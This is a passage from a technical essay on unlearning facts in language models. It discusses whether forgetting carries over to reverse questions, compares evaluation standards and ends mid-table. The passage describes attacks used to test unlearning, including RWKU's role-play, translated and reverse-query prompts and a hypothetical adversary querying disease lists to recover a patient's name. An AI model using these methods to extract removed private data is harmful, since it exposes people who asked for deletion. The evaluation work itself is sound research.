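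The most important difference is that an edit has to create a reverse association to pass BAKE, while unlearning would only have to weaken one that the model already has. The edit must link "capital of England" to "Paris" and make that link stronger than the well-established one to "London". If the two directions share some weights, training on one could easily disturb an existing association in the other without creating a new one. BAKE's near-zero scores are therefore strong evidence that forward training does not add the reverse fact, but weaker evidence that forward unlearning leaves an existing reverse fact intact.

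## The view that both directions share one representation

The evidence for separate storage comes almost entirely from models trained in the ordinary way. A transformer trained differently might store a fact once and use it to answer questions in both directions. Unlearning that Prince William is a son of Prince Charles would then also make the model less likely to answer "Prince Charles" when asked who William's father is, even though the unlearning did not target that answer. Something similar already happens in small experimental models, where an edit to a fact also changes its reverse.

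### A relation as a matrix

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, propose that a model can hold each entity as a vector (a list of numbers) and each relation as a matrix M that links two such vectors. The strength of a fact (h, r, t) is then

$$f_r(h, t) = h^{\top} M\, t$$

Mathematicians call this form bilinear because it is linear in each of the two vectors. The inverse relation needs no matrix of its own. A single number equals its own transpose, so

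$$h^{\top} M\, t = t^{\top} M^{\top} h$$

If the matrix M represents "son", then its transpose represents "father" (leaving mothers aside) and gives the same fact the same score when the two people are swapped.

Two dimensions are enough to see this at work. Let Charles be c = (1, 0), William w = (0, 1) and William's son Prince George g = (−1, 0), with

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

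The product cᵀM gives Charles's son. It equals (0, 1), which is William's vector, so William scores 1 while George and Charles score 0. The product wᵀMᵀ gives William's father and equals (1, 0), which is Charles's vector. The order of the names still matters, because wᵀMc is −1 and the model would not return Charles as William's son. The same matrix links William to George, so applying it twice to Charles's vector gives George's vector, which represents Charles's grandson.

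Now suppose a developer unlearns the forward fact by changing M. The score cᵀMw falls fastest if M moves against the matrix cwᵀ, which has a 1 in its top right corner and zeros elsewhere. Subtracting it once leaves

$$M' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The forward score is now 0, and so is the reverse score, wᵀM′ᵀc. The score for George as William's son is still 1. On these scores, carry-over is 1. If the model had kept a separate matrix for "father", the reverse score would have stayed at 1 and carry-over would have been 0.

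The algebra does not require a real model to use the transpose of its "son" matrix for "father". Even if a model did, carry-over in probabilities would not have to be exactly 1, because a model turns scores into probabilities by comparing candidates, which are possible sons in the forward question and possible fathers in the reverse question.

### Families with missing parents

Kim and colleagues trained transformers with 206 million parameters from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented families of ten people each. The facts used eight relations: husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister. For 500 families, the training text included all 36 facts. For the other 500, it left out the 12 facts that name someone's father or mother. For example, it included the fact that Jacob Scott Wall has a daughter, Colleen, but not that Colleen's father is Jacob. Each family's facts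 made up one document, which appeared in 1,000 shuffled orders. Kim and colleagues then tested whether the models could name the parents in the omitted facts.

The researchers also varied weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step and so discourages solutions that need many large weights. They tried nine settings from 0 to 6, with three random starting points each. All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly. With weight decay below 1.0, every model did badly on the missing parents. At higher settings, some models were nearly perfect and others still failed.

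This is the best evidence that one-way storage is not inherent. All 27 models shared the same architecture, next-token objective and text, so none of those can be enough to cause the reversal curse. The conditions were unusual, though, because the text spelled out both directions for 500 whole families in a fixed format, and the models failed at a weight decay of about 0.1, which is common in training large models.

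Kim and colleagues compared a model that got more than 98% of the missing parents right with one that got fewer than 40%, to find out what the successful models had learned. They fitted three kinds of probe (simple formulas that test what can be read from a model's internal vectors) to each model's vectors at the last token of each name. The bilinear probe used the formula above. The translational probe treated each relation as a fixed vector added to the head's vector. The linear probe treated each relation as multiplying the head's vector by a matrix and adding a constant, which gives the vector from which the model predicts the tail. Guessing within the right family would be correct one time in three.

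In the successful model, the bilinear probe scored above 95% in the middle layers, while the other two probes stayed near or below the guessing rate. In the failing model, all three scored low. The fitted matrices also behaved as the algebra requires. The transpose of the "husband" matrix picked out wives, and the product of the "husband" and "mother" matrices picked out fathers. The transposition test covered only spouses and siblings, probably because "son" can reverse to either "father" or "mother". It therefore did not directly check the relations that the models had to reverse.

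A probe can find structure that the model doesn't use, so the editing experiment matters more. The researchers made 50 separate edits per model, each changing one woman's husband by fine-tuning the output matrix of a single feed-forward layer on the forward fact. They then asked for the new husband's wife, his children and the children's father. Models with and without the reversal curse learned the new husband almost perfectly. The change generally spread to the other facts, including the reverse one, in models without the curse, but almost never did in models with it. Kim and colleagues plot the success rates for the reverse question but give no exact figures.

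They report that a model's best score on the bilinear probe accounted for 94% of the variation in how well its edits spread. I would not rely heavily on that number, because the models tended either to succeed or to fail, and a gap between two clusters can produce a high correlation by itself.

These edits created a reverse association, which unlearning does not require. But the researchers did not separately report whether the model stopped naming the woman as her previous husband's wife, the change most like forgetting.

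### How training can fill in the missing direction

The proof in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* suggests why shrinking the weights would help a model reverse a fact. The proof is for a one-layer transformer with fixed attention, where training converges to the matrix that fits the data with the smallest nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it tends to be small when the rows repeat one another.

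A two-by-two case gives the idea. Let the rows stand for the name in the question, Alice or Bob, and the columns for the name in the answer. Training only on "Alice's husband is Bob" fixes just the top right entry. The matrix on the left shows this, with x for the untrained link from Bob to Alice:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ x & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ x & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

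The matrix on the left has a nuclear norm of 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x is 0, so the reverse link never forms. The matrix on the right adds the identity statements, which link Alice to Alice and Bob to Bob. Its nuclear norm is 2.24 when x is 0 but only 2 when x is 1, because the two rows are then the same. Of the matrices that fit the data, the one with the smallest nuclear norm therefore includes the reverse fact, even though that fact appears in no training example.

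Weight decay also favours a small nuclear norm. When the researchers fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on data about husbands and wives, reverse accuracy was 12% with weight decay of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45, so the useful range was narrow.

The proof also relies on the strong assumption that the vector for "wife" is the exact negative of the vector for "husband", so the model starts with the two relations already opposed. In practice, the effect depended on details that should not matter. Reverse accuracy was nearly 100% when the "names" were numbers of one token each, about 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names. Rewording the identity statements as "The name of Alice is Alice" eliminated the benefit. The models also learned a competing shortcut, answering that the wife of Bob is Bob.

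### One entity, two representations

The bilinear formula assumes that Charles has the same vector whether he appears in the question or in the answer. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that ordinary language models break this assumption. Like Grosse and colleagues, they point to the split between lower layers that read a name and upper layers that produce one. If training never links the representations in these layers, the model has separate representations of Charles for reading his name and for producing it. The term "binding problem" comes from cognitive science, where it refers to how a brain combines scattered information into knowledge about one thing.

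Wang and Sun tested this by representing each invented entity with a single learned vector instead of a name, and using that vector both in questions and as a candidate answer. For one group of entities, the training data stated every fact in both directions. For another group, it stated each fact in only one direction, chosen at random, and the test asked for the other. Standard transformers did well, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. A score of 1 means the right answer always came first, and 0.5 is the score if it always came second.

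The researchers then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, and trained the models to predict the tokens. Accuracy on the held-out reversals fell to 0.0%, regardless of model depth. A transformer trained on next-token prediction could evidently learn reversal when one vector represented each entity, but the training did not produce such a vector from two-token names.

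Wang and Sun also blame what they call entanglement. Let *a* and *b* be the vectors that a layer produces for two people, and let α and β be the hidden activations behind them. If a training step of size η involves both people, the first vector changes by

$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\|\alpha\|^2\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \;-\; \eta\,(\alpha^{\top}\beta)\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

The first term is the correction for *a*. The second is the correction for *b*, which also affects *a* in proportion to the overlap between their activations. Activations for people with similar names tend to overlap more, so learning about one person disturbs what the model has stored about the other.

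Two changes to the design addressed these problems. The first was a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which the model predicts the vector that its own lower layers would produce for the answer, rather than the answer's tokens. The model's representation of Charles in an answer then has to match its representation of Charles in a question. This largely removed the reversal curse, but performance fell as the models became deeper or more entities shared each name token. In deeper models, performance was close to zero when 20 entities shared a token.

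Wang and Sun then replaced part of the lower layers with a memory layer, a very wide layer in which each name activates only a few units, so the units for different names hardly overlap. Performance rose sharply. A wider ordinary network with almost the same number of parameters improved much less, so capacity alone does not explain the gain. Memory layers without JEPA still failed, so separating the entities helps only once each entity has a consistent vector.

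As Wang and Sun acknowledge, they had to know in advance where in the network the entity vectors would form, and their memory layer relies on each entity having exactly one name. A person called both "Prince Charles" and "King Charles III" would not meet that requirement. The designs show that a neural network can learn reversible facts, but they give little reason to think that current commercial models have done so.

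### Damage to the entity itself

Unlearning could also lower both the forward and reverse scores through an entity route, in which it damages the model's representation of a person but not of the relation. In the two-dimensional example, if unlearning shrinks the vector for Charles from (1, 0) to (0.2, 0) and leaves M unchanged, both scores fall from 1 to 0.2 because both use that vector. The score for the fact that George is Charles's grandson also falls to 0.2.

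One could recognise the entity route by that last change. Blurring the model's representation of Charles affects every fact in which he appears, while changing only his link to William need not affect the others. If a model loses the reverse answer and also forgets who Charles's mother was, the loss is weak evidence about how it stores the father–son relation. A test of unlearning therefore needs questions about the same person that were not in the forget set.

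The entity route also depends on the consistency that Wang and Sun found missing. If a model has separate versions of each person for questions and answers, the forward question uses the question version of Charles and the answer version of William, while the reverse question uses the other two. Damage to either version used by the forward question could then leave the reverse question unaffected, so even a model that represents relations well could forget one direction without the other.

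The evidence is mixed. In Kim and colleagues' successful models, edits spread best when made in layers 1 to 4, although the bilinear structure was clearest in layers 6 to 9. They attribute this to the early layers still forming the entity's vector, so that a change there affects everything computed from it later. ROME also edits at the position of the entity's name, but in BAKE its edits almost never carried over to open reverse questions. Those were ordinary pretrained models, and early edits did not spread in Kim and colleagues' failing models either.

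Entanglement could also make unlearning affect unrelated people with similar names. If unlearning changes one person's vector, the second term in the equation above applies part of that change to theirs. The model could then forget facts about them and still answer the reverse question about the person targeted for unlearning.

### Signs of two entries

A model that answers reverse questions correctly might still hold two records of each fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* looked for signs of this in two models that had overcome the reversal curse through masked training. BERT-Large reads text in both directions and fills in hidden words, while Gemma-3 4B is an ordinary next-token model that was trained on a copy of each fact with some words hidden, followed by the full version. Accuracy on held-out reversals was 86.4% for BERT and 45.0% for Gemma on facts about fictional celebrities,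 and 60.2% and 16.7% on comparisons between nonsense words. All four figures fell to 0% when training never required the models to predict the source entity (the head).

The researchers then compared the state of the feed-forward layers just before each model answered. In both models, the state for a forward question did not resemble the state for its reverse, as one might expect it to if the two directions shared a record. They also subtracted one state from the other and trained a simple classifier to tell these differences from the differences between two separate facts. The classifier could not distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts in Gemma, or from two facts about the same source in BERT. The researchers conclude that both models probably store each direction separately, though they acknowledge that their tests could have missed a nonlinear connection between the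 two.

The two-dimensional example suggests that these tests are weaker than they look. Asking for Charles's son produces the vector (0, 1), and asking for William's father produces (1, 0). Both vectors come from the same matrix M, yet they are at right angles, as far apart as unrelated vectors typically are. Subtracting the reverse vector from the forward one gives (−1, 1) for Charles and William but (−1, −1) for William and George, so there is no common direction for a classifier to find. A model with perfectly shared storage could fail both tests, since a state that is about to yield "William" would be expected to differ from one that is about to yield "Charles".

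The fall to 0% is harder to reconcile with a shared record, which should not require practice at naming the source. In a related test, a masked model saw the target entity in every training example but never had to predict it, and it scored 0% when asked for the target in the ordinary forward direction. Apparently a model does not learn to produce a name that it sees only as input. Kim and colleagues' successful models named parents whom the training text had never given as the answer to that question, but the same people had appeared as answers elsewhere, for example as somebody's husband, so the models had practised producing their names.

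### An edit that reaches only one side

Masked diffusion language models are a fairer test of the idea of shared storage than ordinary models. They generate text by filling in hidden tokens and can use the words on both sides of each one. They are trained to recover either entity from the other, so their objective favours neither direction.

In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) traced how two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, recall a fact. They hid the subject, which removed the right answer, and then restored internal states to see which ones brought it back. In LLaDA, the first attention layer copies the wording of the relation into the position of whichever entity is visible. Restoring only that flow of information recovered 84% of the layer's effect. The next eight feed-forward layers then use the combined result to look up the fact. The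 lookup key therefore combines the entity, the relation's wording and the direction of the question. For example, "Paris" in "Paris is the capital of" and "England" in "The capital of England is" give different keys.

If so, a question that uses the second key should not retrieve an edit written under the first. The researchers tested this on the false facts in BAKE. The table gives the percentage of open reverse questions on which the new answer outranked the old one.

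| Edit | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.35 | 20.26 |
| Forward entry only | 22.52 | 20.13 |
| Forward and reverse entries | 42.03 | 72.97 |
| Both entries, fitted to varied versions of the sentence | 63.24 | 83.57 |

The forward edit succeeded about 95% of the time in both models, but results on reverse questions changed only after the researchers added a second entry under the other entity's key. For the last row, they fitted both entries to copies of the sentence with some of the relation's words hidden, so that the entries depended less on the sentence's exact wording.

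Guo and colleagues also measured how strongly a question activates the edit, using the fraction at the end of the ROME formula. On LLaDA, activation of a forward edit was 0.61 on paraphrases, 0.08 on reverse questions, and 0.03 on questions about other subjects. Adding a reverse entry raised activation on reverse questions to 0.56.

The method partly determines the result, because it writes each entry under a single key that other keys then miss. But constrained fine-tuning, which does not choose a key, did no better, leaving reverse scores at 19.94% for LLaDA and 18.42% for Dream, slightly below where they started. A stronger objection is that these scores, like BAKE's in general, measure the new fact and don't show what happened to the old fact's reverse question. Also, neither model was trained under the conditions that worked for Kim and colleagues. Still, the study makes it hard to argue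 that two-way attention is enough to produce shared storage.

### Recalling a fact before reversing it

Even a model trained on many reversed facts can fail to reverse others. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, trained transformers from scratch on 20,000 facts about 1,000 entities and on the reversals of all but 200 of those facts. The models recalled the forward facts and could reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt, but they scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals. The title refers to experiments in which rats wandered through a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty, and later went straight to the food or water when they needed it. Lampinen and colleagues argue that neural networks mostly lack this ability to store information for a purpose other than the current one.

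This result seems to conflict with the family experiment, where models trained on 500 complete families could work out the missing parents in 500 others. Among other differences, Kim and colleagues' families included chains of related facts (a mother's husband is the father) as well as reversals, and their models succeeded only with strong weight decay. Either difference could explain the contrasting results, so training data alone does not determine whether both directions share one representation.

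Lampinen and colleagues' remedy leaves the stored facts unchanged. During both training and testing, they placed the document containing the forward fact in the prompt, among irrelevant ones. The models then answered the missing reversals very well. This depended on training documents that showed other facts together with their reverses. Models trained without such documents scored only about 12%.

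Retrieval of this kind could let forgetting carry over without any shared representation. A model that reasons before answering may recall that Charles has a son called William, write that down, and then find William's father in its own text. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5's reverse gap was smaller when it reasoned, as expected if models sometimes do this. Unlearning the forward fact would prevent this and could lower reverse accuracy, even if the weights stored each direction separately. However, the model must think of Charles before it can recall anything about his sons, whereas in the experiment the researchers supplied the right document.

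A system that looks up outside documents avoids that difficulty, but unlearning doesn't stop it from answering. If it can find a page that names Charles's sons, it can answer both questions, however a developer has changed its weights.

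## Whether the reverse answer ought to disappear

Suppose a developer has trained away the answer to "Who is a son of Prince Charles?" and the model still names Charles as William's father. Some researchers would call this failed unlearning. Others would call it the correct result, and would object if the reverse answer had disappeared too. They disagree because they compare the model with different ideals: a model that never saw certain documents, one from which nobody could work out the fact, or one that knows nothing about the person.

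### A model that never saw the documents

The oldest standard concerns data, not answers. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should keep the term "machine unlearning" for methods that aim to match the retrained model. Let F be the forget set, Θ′ the unlearned model and Θ_R a model trained on everything except F. Unlearning succeeds if

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\, \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

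Training involves chance, so 𝓛 stands for the distribution of models each procedure could produce. Dist measures the difference between the two distributions, in weights or in behaviour, and τ is the largest acceptable difference. The condition does not require the model to stop answering any particular question. If the retained documents also state the fact, the retrained model can answer from them, and Yoon and colleagues hold that a correctly unlearned model should be able to as well.

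Text about the royal family mentions Charles and William in both orders. If F contains only the sentences that put Charles first, the retrained model still learns from the remaining sentences that William's father is Charles. The reverse answer should therefore survive, and removing it is an error.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) call this goal "untraining" in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. They reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, of which the forget set may be only a sample. The unlearned model should then match one trained without any example of the concept. Their example is a dataset of shapes with a forget set of two circles and a star. After untraining, the model still recognises the two circles because it has seen many other circles, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain in the dataset. After unlearning,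 it fails on all circles and stars.

In the royal example, untraining the sentences that put Charles first should leave the reverse answer in place, while unlearning the relationship should remove both answers. The two goals coincide if the forget set contains every sentence that states the relationship, in either order.

Triantafillou and colleagues also use a quantity that shows how much reverse forgetting untraining should cause. The cross-influence of a training example *z* on some other example is

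$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{trained on } D) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{trained on } D \text{ without } z)$$

where D is the full training set. If one removes all of F instead of a single example, and takes the reverse question as the other example, this difference is the amount by which the reverse score ought to fall. The reversal-curse experiments suggest that it is often close to zero, since learning a fact in one order did nothing for the other.

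The correct carry-over for untraining is therefore whatever retraining would produce, which may be far below 1. Suppose retraining without F lowers the probability of the correct forward answer from 0.90 to 0.10 and the probability of the correct reverse answer from 0.90 to 0.86. The correct carry-over is the reverse drop divided by the forward drop, 0.04/0.80, or 0.05. A method with a carry-over near 1 would have removed something the model learned from the retained text.

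In practice, it is often unclear what F is. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that researchers working on large pretrained models do not control the training data, which may not even contain their forget sets. A researcher who writes the pair "Who is a son of Prince Charles? Prince William" has not said which documents it stands for. The reverse answer should remain if the pair stands for the sentences that put Charles first, but it should disappear if the pair stands for every sentence about the relationship. Tests on real people, such as RWKU, usually have no retrained model that could settle the question.

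Yoon and colleagues accept that retraining a large commercial model is rarely possible. They suggest using a stated substitute, such as a smaller retraining experiment or a copy of the model from before it saw F. Failing that, they suggest that researchers describe the work as suppression or editing, because "make the model forget this fact" doesn't specify how much the model should forget. If the fact is that Paris is the capital of France, the request leaves open whether the model should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Somebody has to decide, because the training data doesn't determine the answer. Somebody also has to decide whether the model should still answer the reverse question, unless the request names the documents.

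This is a good argument about terminology, but it does not make the reverse answer harmless. Yoon and colleagues agree that keeping information from users is a legitimate and often sufficient goal. A developer with that goal needs a standard for the fact itself.

### A fact that nobody can work out again

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) propose such a standard in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*. In their example, which uses an invented family, the developer wants the model to unlearn the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model still contains the facts that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, anyone who extracts those two facts can deduce the third.

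Let K be the facts the model knew before unlearning, U the facts it has lost, and R a set of logical rules. The deductive closure Ω contains the facts the model still knows and everything one can derive from them by applying the rules as often as necessary. A method has deeply unlearned the target fact *k* if

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U,\; R)$$

Their test, EDU-RELAT, has 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules for the family relationships. Wu and colleagues print the ten rules that conclude that somebody is a person's child. Two of these are inverse rules that need only one fact:

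$$(B, \text{father}, A) \rightarrow (A, \text{child}, B) \qquad\quad (B, \text{mother}, A) \rightarrow (A, \text{child}, B)$$

The first means that if B's father is A, then A's child is B. The other eight combine two facts, such as a parent and a sibling. (As printed, two of them also turn a child's spouse into a child, which looks like a mistake in the table.)

Four facts about the royal family show how the rules work:

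1. Charles's child is William.
2. William's father is Charles.
3. Harry's father is Charles.
4. William's brother is Harry.

If a developer removes only fact 1, it still follows from fact 2, the retained inverse, by the father rule with William as B and Charles as A. Removing fact 2 as well is not enough, because under another of the printed rules, B is a man's child if the man is the father of B's brother, and facts 3 and 4 meet that condition. The developer must therefore also remove fact 3 or fact 4.

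Wu and colleagues call a set of removals minimal if it blocks every deduction of the target and no smaller part of it does. Two sets are minimal here: facts 1, 2 and 3, and facts 1, 2 and 4. Their "recall" score is the largest share of any minimal set that a method removes. A method that removes only the forward fact scores one third.

Fact 2 belongs to both sets because an inverse rule has only one fact to remove, whereas a two-fact rule lets the developer choose which to remove. So whenever R contains the relevant inverse rule, deep unlearning has failed if the inverse fact survives.

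Not every pair of relations has such a rule. "Charles's child is William" implies only that Charles is a parent, so deducing "father" requires another fact, such as that Charles is a man. EDU-RELAT is also not a strict test of reverse questions. Its questions, such as "Who is Richard Perry to Reid Perry?", give both names, and the model has to supply the relation, in this case "Father". Passing or failing such a question doesn't necessarily show whether a model can produce Charles's name when given William's.

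An obvious objection to the deduction standard is that unlearning one fact can require removing many, sometimes more than ten in EDU-RELAT. Wu and colleagues tried four methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, on four models, and none reached a recall of 0.8 while preserving 80% of the other facts. The choice between minimal sets is also arbitrary. The definition doesn't specify whether the model should forget that Harry is William's brother or that Charles is Harry's father, and nobody asked it to forget either. Yoon and colleagues make a similar complaint about approaches based on knowledge graphs, because the training data doesn't help determine how far a deletion should spread.

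That complaint is much weaker when applied to reverse answers. The inverse fact is in every minimal set, so nobody has to choose arbitrarily whether to remove it, and it gives the same information as the target in different words. One can think that blocking the longer deductions removes too many other facts and still hold that the model should forget "William's father is Charles".

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, make the opposite objection, that fixed rules catch too little. Unlearning may remove from a model the fact that a person is a company's chief executive but leave the facts that the person oversees its operations, attends its board meetings and signs its executive decisions. Those facts don't strictly imply that the person is the chief executive, but they make it easy to guess. Wei and colleagues therefore have a judge, either a person or a strong language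 model, score how well the remaining facts support the target fact. The target fact counts as unlearned if the score is at or below a chosen limit.

Their definition covers any indirect probe of the relation, so a reverse answer that reveals the fact would count against the method. Their test is less suited to finding such an answer because it starts from the subject of the target fact and looks for chains of facts that lead to the object. It also checks each fact with a question that names both entities and offers "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as answers.

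*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) bears most directly on reverse questions. Its benchmark, SUITE, tests each fact through direct questions, reverse questions and contextual clues. A direct question might be how many seconds after liftoff the space shuttle Challenger broke apart, and its reverse is which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. The fact counts as forgotten only if none of the questions, in any of their rewordings, gets the model to reveal it.

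Peleg and colleagues say that the reverse question shows whether the model has forgotten the fact or merely avoids stating it when the topic is named. This assumes that both answers come from one memory. If the model stores each direction separately, it may have completely lost the forward memory and kept the reverse one. A reverse answer is therefore not necessarily evidence that the forward answer is still in the weights, though it may still be unacceptable to the person who asked for the deletion.

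### Forgetting a person

Sometimes the request concerns a person rather than a fact. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes the forget set, which the developer trains on, from a wider target set, which contains everything the model knows about the entity and on which success depends. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of the actor Jackie Chan, about whom the model should no longer reproduce any information, however a user phrases the question.

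By this standard, the direction of a question doesn't matter. If the entity is Charles, then "Who is William's father?" is in scope because the answer is Charles, even if every question in the forget set began with his name. A developer cannot excuse a surviving reverse answer because nobody trained against it. But according to *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), many methods still act only on the listed examples.

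The tests may also miss the problem. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* uses an entire TOFU-style dataset as its target set, on the grounds that the dataset contains everything the model has learned about the invented authors. Since most questions in TOFU name the author, a model could do well on that set without having to produce the name.

The weakness of the entity standard is that most facts about one entity are also facts about another. "William's father is Charles" is also a fact about William, whom nobody has asked the model to forget. Yoon and colleagues raise the same difficulty with the request "forget Stephen King", which could cover his life, his books, quotations from them or discussion of their film adaptations. "Who wrote *The Shining*?" could count as a question about King or about the novel, and evaluators have to decide which before they can score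 the model. A developer who avoids the decision by suppressing King's name everywhere will damage much knowledge that is not about him.

Unlearning can also remove more than the person wants. *FAME* (2025) describes users who ask to have certain details removed, such as their contact information or employment history, but are content for the model to keep the rest.

### Questions with many right answers

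The reverse questions so far have each had one right answer, but "Who was born in Taipei?" has many. Forgetting one person's birthplace should remove only that person's name from the answers. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) treats added facts in the same way. When an edit adds a fact about a relation such as "sibling", the new answer joins the existing ones and does not replace them.

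Suppose a model can name twenty people born in Taipei and, when asked for one, gives each a probability of 0.05. One of them, Mei, asks for her birthplace to be forgotten. Ideally, her probability falls close to zero and each of the other nineteen rises to about 0.053. A test that accepts any true answer would score the model as correct both before and after, so it could not detect the change. A test that accepts only "Mei" would mark the original model wrong 95% of the time, so the score could fall by at most 5 percentage points. A model that refused to answer would appear to have forgotten Mei perfectly on the second test, even though it had also lost the nineteen answers it should have kept.

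Strict reverse tests therefore suit relations whose inverse is functional, meaning that the reverse question has exactly one correct answer. "Capital of" is functional in both directions. "Born in" is functional only from person to city, because each person has one birthplace but many people are born in the same city, so it does not suit a strict reverse test.

The BAKE benchmark for model editing asks only yes-or-no questions when the inverse has many right answers. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of *The Trial*, where the prompt "Kafka has written" could just as correctly continue with *The Metamorphosis* or *The Castle*. A yes-or-no question avoids this problem, but the model no longer has to produce the name it should have forgotten.

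Another remedy is to add details until only one answer fits. Peleg and colleagues instruct the language model that writes questions for SUITE not to use clues that other events share. Challenger and Columbia were both lost with crews of seven, so a question about Challenger needs a further detail, such as its failure 73 seconds after launch.

But the added detail can give the answer away by itself. A model that has unlearned where Mei was born might still name her from the date when asked which novelist was born in Taipei on a certain date. Asking the question again without "in Taipei" would show how much the date contributes. When a relation has many correct answers, a more direct measure is the probability of the name, compared with its probability before unlearning and with those of the other correct names.

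### A patient's diagnosis

An invented patient, Nora Lind, has Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder. The training data includes a hospital newsletter that gives her name and then her diagnosis, and a newspaper article about the disease that lists her among people who have it. She asks the developer to remove her diagnosis, and the developer trains the model to stop answering "What illness does Nora Lind have?" When asked who has Huntington's disease, the model still names her.

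Under the retraining standard, whether the reverse answer should disappear depends on which documents the deletion request covers. Triantafillou and colleagues class the deletion of a user's data for privacy as untraining. If Nora's request covers only the newsletter, a retrained model could still learn about her from the article, so it is correct for the reverse answer to survive. If her request covers both documents and there are no others, the retrained model would have no source for her name, and a surviving reverse answer is a failure. Her privacy therefore depends on finding every document that mentions her illness. If the search misses one, even a perfect method would preserve whatever the model learned from it.

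Under the deduction standard, the method has failed whichever documents the request covers, because "Nora Lind is one of the people who have Huntington's disease" implies "Nora Lind has Huntington's disease" in one step. An adversary who knows only her name could use a program to quickly ask the model who has each disease on a long list and check the answers for her name. By Wei and colleagues' looser test, the method might also fail if the model retained the fact that she takes a drug that doctors prescribe for little besides Huntington's.

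The risk depends on how readily the model gives Nora's name. Huntington's disease has many patients, and most people who ask for one will get a famous name, such as the singer Woody Guthrie. If Nora's name comes up only in very long lists, the leak is smaller than it would be for a disease with one known patient, though someone who can read the model's probabilities may still find her. Either way, the model should go on naming Guthrie. Refusing to name anyone with the disease would protect Nora, but it would also withhold public information that she never asked anyone to remove.

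The entity standard also counts the reverse answer as a failure, but it requires the model to forget Nora's job and published poems too. SUITE includes a real case of the narrower request, in which the model has to forget Steve Jobs's illness and treatment while still answering questions about his life and career.

The deduction standard fits Nora's case best, at least for the one-step inverse. Her complaint is that people can learn about her illness from the model, and they learn the same thing whether they ask the forward or the reverse question. The retraining standard fits the hospital's case if it wants its newsletter out of the training data because it owns the text. The right comparison is then a model that never saw the newsletter, and the hospital has no claim on what the model learned from the newspaper.

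## What tests of unlearned models have found

To measure how much forgetting carries over to reverse questions, a developer needs forward and reverse scores from before and after unlearning. The developer also has to train on forward questions alone, because training on both directions could remove both answers however the model stores them. Several benchmarks include reverse questions, but most lack some of these scores or involve training on more than forward questions. In the benchmark that comes closest to meeting these requirements, reverse scores usually fall less than forward scores, but the gap varies widely with the model, the unlearning method and the measure of forgetting.

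### Reverse questions as an attack

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark, used reverse questions to attack models that seemed to have forgotten a person. The researchers chose 200 famous people, such as Stephen King, and tried to make models forget everything about them, usually one person at a time. GPT-4 wrote test questions from the people's Wikipedia pages, and the researchers kept those that Llama-3-8B could already answer. The final 13,131 questions include 6,984 attacks of nine kinds. Some tell the model to play an expert, for example, and others are in French, German or Spanish. Reverse queries, another of the nine kinds, give information about the person and ask for the name.

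Before unlearning, Llama-3-8B had a ROUGE-L score of 76.4 on ordinary questions and 77.7 on attacks, so the attacks were no harder for the original model. The scores fell to 31.6 and 46.7 after gradient ascent on all of its weights, and to 21.0 and 24.8 after NPO. The attack scores are averages over all nine kinds of attack. According to Jin and colleagues, reverse queries were among the four most effective kinds, along with multiple-choice questions, commands before the question and encouraging phrases after it.

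Carry-over cannot be calculated from these results because most of the methods trained on the original model's descriptions of the person, not on forward questions. These descriptions repeat the person's name, and gradient ascent makes every word in them less likely, including the name. The reverse queries therefore brought back names that the training had directly discouraged. This is a reason for caution about relying on these methods, but it is little evidence of whether forgetting spreads from one direction to the other.

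Refusal training came closer to one-way unlearning, because it used questions about the person. It lowered the score on ordinary questions from 76.4 to 13.4 and the score on attacks from 77.7 to 22.8. But the score for filling in blanks in Wikipedia sentences fell only from 85.9 to 72.7, so the model had mostly learned to decline questions. A low score on reverse questions after refusal training could likewise be due to the question format, and the model might still give the same fact when asked to fill in a missing name.

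### When the forward scores are missing

*Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) introduced UGBench, a benchmark that scores reverse questions separately. Its 96 reverse questions come from ZsRE, a collection of questions about real people and things. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the dataset, applied 14 unlearning methods and compared the resulting models with one fine-tuned only on the retain set. They also tested questions that use another name for the subject and questions that need one more step of reasoning. The table gives results for some of the methods. Scores are out of 100, and lower scores mean more forgetting. "Probability" is the average per-token probability of the right answer.

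| Method | Reverse, ROUGE-L | Reverse, probability | Other name, ROUGE-L | One further step, ROUGE-L |
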